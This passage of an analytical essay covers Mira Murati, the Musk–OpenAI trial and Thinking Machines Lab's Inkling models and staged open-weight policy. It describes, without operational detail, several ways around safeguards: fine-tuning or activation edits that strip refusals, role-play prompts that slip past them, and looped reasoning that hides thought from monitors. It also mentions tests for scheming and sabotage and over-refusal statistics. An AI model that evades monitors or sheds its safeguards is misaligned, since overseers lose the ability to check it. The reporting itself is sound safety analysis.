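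OpenAI defended itself partly by questioning Musk's motives. It argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of his own AI company, xAI, Bloomberg Government reported. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios. Neither point addresses what Murati said about Altman's honesty. OpenAI's lawyers had made a more useful point when they questioned Sutskever, showing how much of the memo relied on things Murati had told him and nobody had checked. That weakens the memo considerably, but it does less to weaken her testimony about the safety review, because there she was describing her own conversations.

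The court dismissed Musk's case without deciding who was right. On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to "dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal, PBS reported.

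Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained that jurors would otherwise have considered whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations and broken promises to him. So even a full verdict would not have settled whether Altman misled Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, and neither her testimony nor his side's victory settles it.

### Was the dispute about safety?

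The directors had safety-related reasons of their own for distrusting Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two. In winter 2022 he told the board that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also kept quiet to the directors about a GPT-4 test that Microsoft ran in India before the committee had approved it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India deployment among the red flags for the board, but says Murati and Sutskever complained about Altman's "conflict-averse management style".

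Microsoft's executives did not see Altman's removal as a safety dispute. In a 19 November email to colleagues, published in part in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), Scott wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". *Why Sam Altman was fired*, an Indian trade publication's summary of the email, describes a fight over computing chips and bruised egos, and a board that was not up to the job. Scott was outside OpenAI and worked for a company that had taken Altman's side, so his email is better evidence of what Microsoft believed than of why the directors acted.

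None of this shows that Altman was trying to release a dangerous model, or that Murati turned on him to prevent one. She described her complaints as managerial, which is the most believable account, though it also suited her as a witness who had helped to bring him back. But "management" understates the GPT-4 Turbo episode. A review body can examine only the models that executives send to it. If a chief executive wrongly says that the lawyers have waived a review, or that a committee has approved a feature, the procedure can fail without anyone openly deciding to ignore it.

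Murati had seen this firsthand when she helped to reinstate him. In the messages and the letter that Field quotes, neither she nor her colleagues ask for stronger safety reviews in return. By 2026 she placed more weight on such rules. When Chang asked whether people should trust Altman, she avoided the question and said governance should not "hinge on one person" because even well-intentioned people make mistakes. The same principle applies to her own company, where she has voting control.

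### Her departure in September 2024

Murati stayed for another ten months. When she resigned on 25 September 2024, she said she wanted time and space for her own exploration. She gave no leaving date, promised a smooth transition and told her colleagues she would "still be rooting for you all", as Brice reported. Altman replied that it was "hard to overstate" how much she had meant to OpenAI.

Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced their departures the same day. Zoph later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Murati. Sutskever had already left in May. *Only one person is left from this iconic photo of the OpenAI leadership team* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) illustrated the departures with a picture of Altman and his senior colleagues. The headline slightly exaggerates, because Brockman was on leave and later came back.

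She left while OpenAI was trying to raise $6.5 billion at a reported valuation of $150 billion. The company was also planning a restructuring that would remove the cap on investors' profits and might give Altman a 7% stake, according to Fortune (2024), which cited Bloomberg for the figure. Another Fortune article (2024) suggested that investors would probably prefer a leadership team without anyone associated with the attempt to remove Altman. That is a reasonable guess, but it is not evidence that anyone forced her out. The reported arguments over the release dates of GPT-4o and o1 are another possible reason for her departure. She has not publicly given either reason.

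Chang asked her in 2026 whether she had been running towards something or away from something. Murati said it was "most definitely" towards something, "once I figured out what the thing was". The second half of that answer implies that she resigned before she knew what she would do next, much as her farewell note had suggested. By then she had a company to promote and good reason to describe her exit as the start of it. She may also have had enough of working for Altman, who by her sworn account had made an "incredibly hard job" harder.

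## What has Thinking Machines Lab promised, and what has it done?

At OpenAI, Murati could prepare a launch or argue for delaying one, but other people made the final decision. She makes that decision at Thinking Machines Lab, so its releases are better evidence of how she chooses to deploy AI.

She launched the company on 18 February 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025). In its launch statement, Thinking Machines Lab complained that a few top laboratories held most of the knowledge of how to train advanced AI, and that people found the resulting systems hard to adapt to their own needs and values. It promised to publish papers and code often, and to build systems that work with people instead of concentrating only on ones that work alone. It also made three safety commitments:

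- to keep a high safety bar, which meant preventing misuse of its released models while leaving users as free as possible
- to share good practice and recipes for building safe AI with the rest of the industry
- to speed up outside research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) by sharing code, datasets and the specifications that set out how its models should behave

The company planned to learn from real use, as Murati had advocated at OpenAI. It expected the lessons from red-teaming and monitoring after release to still apply to stronger systems. It did not promise open weights, and its commitment to prevent misuse becomes much harder to keep once anyone can download a model.

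### Tinker and the interaction models

In October 2025, the company released its first product, Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Customers supply the data and decide what the training should reward, and the company runs the job on its own computers. Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, an investment research profile, reports that Tinker uses LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added parameters.

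Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in ways that prompting alone does not reliably achieve. In one demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab had a model use Tinker to retrain itself never to write the letter "e". A customer could use the same technique to stop a model refusing harmful requests. The company can watch for this and cut the customer off, but that is only modest protection when the model's weights are public, because the customer can download the same model and retrain it elsewhere.

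In May 2026 the company previewed its interaction models, which take in speech, text and video and respond in speech and text, continuously instead of in turns. Its mission essay, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, argues that people who work together interrupt each other, gesture and change their minds aloud, and that a text box with a long wait leaves no room for that. The company wants to build live conversation into the model itself, so that the training that makes a model smarter also makes it a better collaborator. In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, Murati compared people and AI working together to a "tandem bike".

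The essay justifies this by contrasting chess with practical work. A chess engine can learn alone because its goal is fixed and the whole board is visible, but a chef's or shopkeeper's know-how is local, keeps changing and is hard to write down, so the company thinks AI must keep learning from the people who have it. This is a good reason to build tools people can customise, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay involved, since an employer may settle for a system that does the job adequately without them.

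The company's newer models have also become more autonomous. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) highlights the model's gains in long tasks carried out alone, after training on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. The company also dropped the audio input that its first models had, and gave no reason for the change, according to 박정환 (2026) in *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저*, a post on a Korean developers' forum. This breaks no promise, because the launch statement never ruled out autonomous systems, but a model that works alone for hours and cannot take audio input is some distance from the idea of people and AI working together.

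### Inkling and its safety tests

The company released Inkling, the first model it trained from scratch, on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses 41 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), because it sends each token to a few of its 256 specialised parts. It accepts text, images and audio, and produces text. The licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model. Fortune (2026) noted that developers get the model without its training data or source code, so outsiders can change Inkling more easily than they can find out how the company made it.

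The company described its safety tests in Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Its own staff tested whether Inkling could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also tried harmful prompts in 17 languages, mixed with harmless ones that looked similar. Four outside organisations had early access:

- Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on general misuse.
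- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including conversations about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cyberattacks.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew someone was testing it.

Handshake AI's work covers the kind of harm alleged in the Raine lawsuit against OpenAI.

In the most useful experiment, the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, as anyone can do with published weights, and then repeated the weapons and cyber tests. These versions gave no more help than open-weight models that were already available. But as the company describes it, the experiment removed the model's refusals without teaching it anything new about weapons, and a determined group could try to do both.

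Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports scores on FORTRESS, a benchmark that pairs adversarial requests with benign ones. Higher scores are better on both. Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial requests and 95.9% on the benign ones. The five open-weight models it was compared with scored between 36.0% and 77.6% on the adversarial requests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a closed model, scored 96.0% on the adversarial requests but only 55.1% on the benign ones. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports a lower adversarial score for the smaller model, 71.6%.

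These are respectable results for a safeguard that users can remove. The company also found that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests that were indirect or framed as role-play, and it advised developers to add their own filters. That is sensible advice for a business running a chatbot, but someone who downloads the model to cause harm will ignore it.

The company published much less about the more serious dangers. Neither card gives scores for the weapons, cyber or sabotage tests, only the conclusion that the models added no material risk beyond what open-weight models already posed. The company also chose the outside testers and summarised their findings itself. It wrote that they had found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk or, "where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of existing models. Readers can't tell which finding applies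 to which kind of danger.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies, and that the accompanying document on training data contained "almost nothing of interest". AIAL, a research group that grades summaries of training data, gave Inkling's a C+. Murati declined to name Sora's data sources when she was at OpenAI. Her company says Inkling's data is publicly available, acquired from third parties or synthetic. That is hardly more informative, and it is disappointing from a company that set out to make AI better understood.

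### Can a company release open weights in steps?

Iterative deployment works best when a developer can act on what it learns. Thinking Machines Lab cannot cut off someone running Inkling on their own machines the way OpenAI could cut off a GPT-3 customer. Murati co-signed the 2020 announcement in which OpenAI made this argument.

Thinking Machines Lab now accepts most of that argument. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published after the first two Inkling models, it acknowledged that nobody can reverse a release, that users can train refusals away, and that publishing weights indiscriminately would be unsafe. It cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. Defenders could use such a model to repair their systems, but attackers could use it against everyone who had not yet installed the repairs. The company does not claim to know which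 effect would be larger.

Thinking Machines Lab has two main reasons for publishing weights anyway. First, outsiders can study a model properly only if they have its weights. Researchers learned how shallow refusals are by working on open models. They found, for example, that they could switch refusals off by removing a single pattern from a model's internal activity. Second, the company argued in its mission essay that every model carries the values of whoever trained it, and that if a few companies set the values of all AI, whoever captures those companies gains enormous power. Published weights let people who disagree with a model's values change the model. This is a serious argument, but people with dangerous values can change the model too. The company recognises the problem and says it is researching ways to make models safer without taking ownership away from users.

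One idea is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. The company suspects that much of what a model knows about biological weapons comes from particular documents, such as laboratory protocols, rather than general reasoning. If so, developers could leave those documents out of the training data. Early experiments elsewhere have had some success, but a capable model might work out the missing material. The company calls this an open question, and the Inkling card says only that filtering "may" serve safety purposes.

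Its more immediate answer is to release models in stages. A developer can offer a hosted model to a small group, then to the public under monitoring, then for fine-tuning through a service such as Tinker, and finally as open weights. Each stage gives defenders time to prepare and the developer evidence about misuse, and the developer can stop at any stage. Thinking Machines treats fine-tuning as a middle step because it allows more misuse than a chatbot does, but the provider can still monitor customers and revoke their access.

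The company has applied this unevenly:

| Model | Announced | Parameters (total / used per token) | Release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July 2026 | 975 billion / 41 billion | Same day |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July 2026, after a preview on 15 July | 276 billion / 12 billion | Same day |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 594 billion / 17 billion | Planned for the following week, after a period on Tinker only |
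| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November 2026 | 26.4 billion / 3.4 billion | Same day |

With its first two models, the company was in much the same position as OpenAI with GPT-2 in 2019. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) made the same comparison and suggested that the company, like OpenAI, might decide case by case and keep some later models closed.

Inkling 2 Small was the first model to go through the hosted stage. According to Thinking Machines Lab, customers could fine-tune it on Tinker but could not download the results until the weights were released. The company had also tested early versions under another name on OpenCode, a coding tool, to see how they handled real work. But it planned only about a week between the Tinker launch and the release of the weights, and it announced that plan before outside testers had finished. A week may be enough to complete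 a set of tests, but it is very little time to find out how people will misuse a model. Long after GPT-3 launched, OpenAI was still finding forms of misuse it had not expected.

In its defence, the company says the stages have to move quickly, or defenders will be practising on outdated models. It can also point out that stronger open models already exist. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave the model 31 points on its index of general ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small, and calculated that it would become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China when published. A Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored slightly higher.

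That defence can let risk build up. If every developer asks only whether its model adds much to the risk from models already available, each can add a little, and the next will compare its model with more dangerous ones. The company has said that the comparison is "important but not sufficient". It will also become less useful as Inkling improves, because the developer of the strongest open-weight model cannot point to a stronger one.

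### A model that runs on a laptop

Inkling 2 Mini tests the policy in a different way, because it runs on a good laptop. The most compact version of the original Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, which puts it beyond most individuals, and Inkling-Small needs 180. Inkling 2 Mini takes up about 20 gigabytes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes how its researchers took the model on a flight, where it built a playable flight simulator without an internet connection. Constantin (2026) made the demonstration her headline in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*. Running the model offline appeals to anyone who values privacy, and it also means that no provider can see what the user is doing.

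The design raises a separate safety question. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of bad intentions, but Inkling 2 Mini does more of its reasoning without writing it out. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) explains that the model has 24 layers, the successive stages that process each token, and runs the middle 12 three times, so each token gets 48 layers of processing.

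To find out how much this hides, Thinking Machines Lab built a research version in which it could vary the number of passes. The longest task the model could manage without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need, rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, the model kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it had trained with. Its written reasoning became shorter but stayed readable, and extra passes did not make it more likely to sabotage its work in tests.

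The looped design hides some reasoning, though not much in these results. Thirty-seven seconds of human work is too little for an elaborate scheme. But the figure more than doubled with two extra passes, and other developers may use many more passes.

### How the safety commitments have fared

The company has done more to keep its promise to help outside researchers than to keep its other promises. It published the research version of Inkling 2 Mini, which people who study monitoring could not easily build themselves, and released code for using Tinker. It also announced grants for safety research on the platform. There is less evidence of the datasets it promised.

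Thinking Machines Lab has partly kept its promise to share safety recipes. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains the company's reasoning and identifies what it has not worked out, including what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage and what should stop it. The company said it would publish a more detailed framework covering those points. Without that framework, outsiders cannot check whether a particular release followed the company's own rules.

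The promise to prevent misuse has changed most. The company can still try to keep it on Tinker, but for published weights it has adopted the standard that a release should not add materially to the risk other open models already pose. That standard is reasonable for a model of Inkling's ability, but it is much weaker than preventing misuse.

### Who can stop a release at her own company?

In her June interview, Murati warned that the AI industry had too few structural checks. Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation, but she has a deciding vote on its board, and the founders' shares carry extra votes. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman in 2023, though he was soon reinstated. It is hard to see how anyone at Thinking Machines Lab could dismiss Murati without her agreement.

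One argument for this arrangement is that it lets Murati refuse investors' demands. The company raised $2 billion in its first funding round in 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion, Axios reported, and investors on that scale may eventually want it to stop giving models away. Whatever its voting rules, the company still relies on a large supplier, Nvidia, with which it has a computing agreement and whose systems it used to train Inkling-Small. Founder control also doesn't protect the mission if Murati changes her mind or makes a mistake, which was her own objection to governance that depends on one person.

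Other founders might have acted as an informal check on Murati. Contrary Research lists five co-founders besides her, all from OpenAI, including Lilian Weng, who had worked on safety there as a vice president. Two of the five, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, were among those who left in January 2026. Their departure left fewer people with the standing to challenge Murati, though it is not evidence of a dispute about safety.

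Thinking Machines Lab has not published a procedure for deciding whether to release a model. In its open-weights policy, the company says that decisions to move a model to the next stage should be based on evidence, but it doesn't name a person or committee that could block a release. OpenAI at least had a deployment safety board separate from its chief executive.

Open weights limit Murati's power in one respect, because people who had downloaded Inkling could keep using and altering it even if she changed the company's direction. But open weights don't let anyone stop her from publishing something dangerous.

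Murati has not called for government to supply the missing check either. The mission essay and the open-weights policy propose no law or regulator, and neither she nor the company appears to have taken a public position on the autumn 2026 proposals to slow the development of the most advanced models. In 2023 she named models with "dangerous capabilities" as an early priority for regulation. Her company's policy covers the same kind of model but lets the company judge when one is safe to publish.
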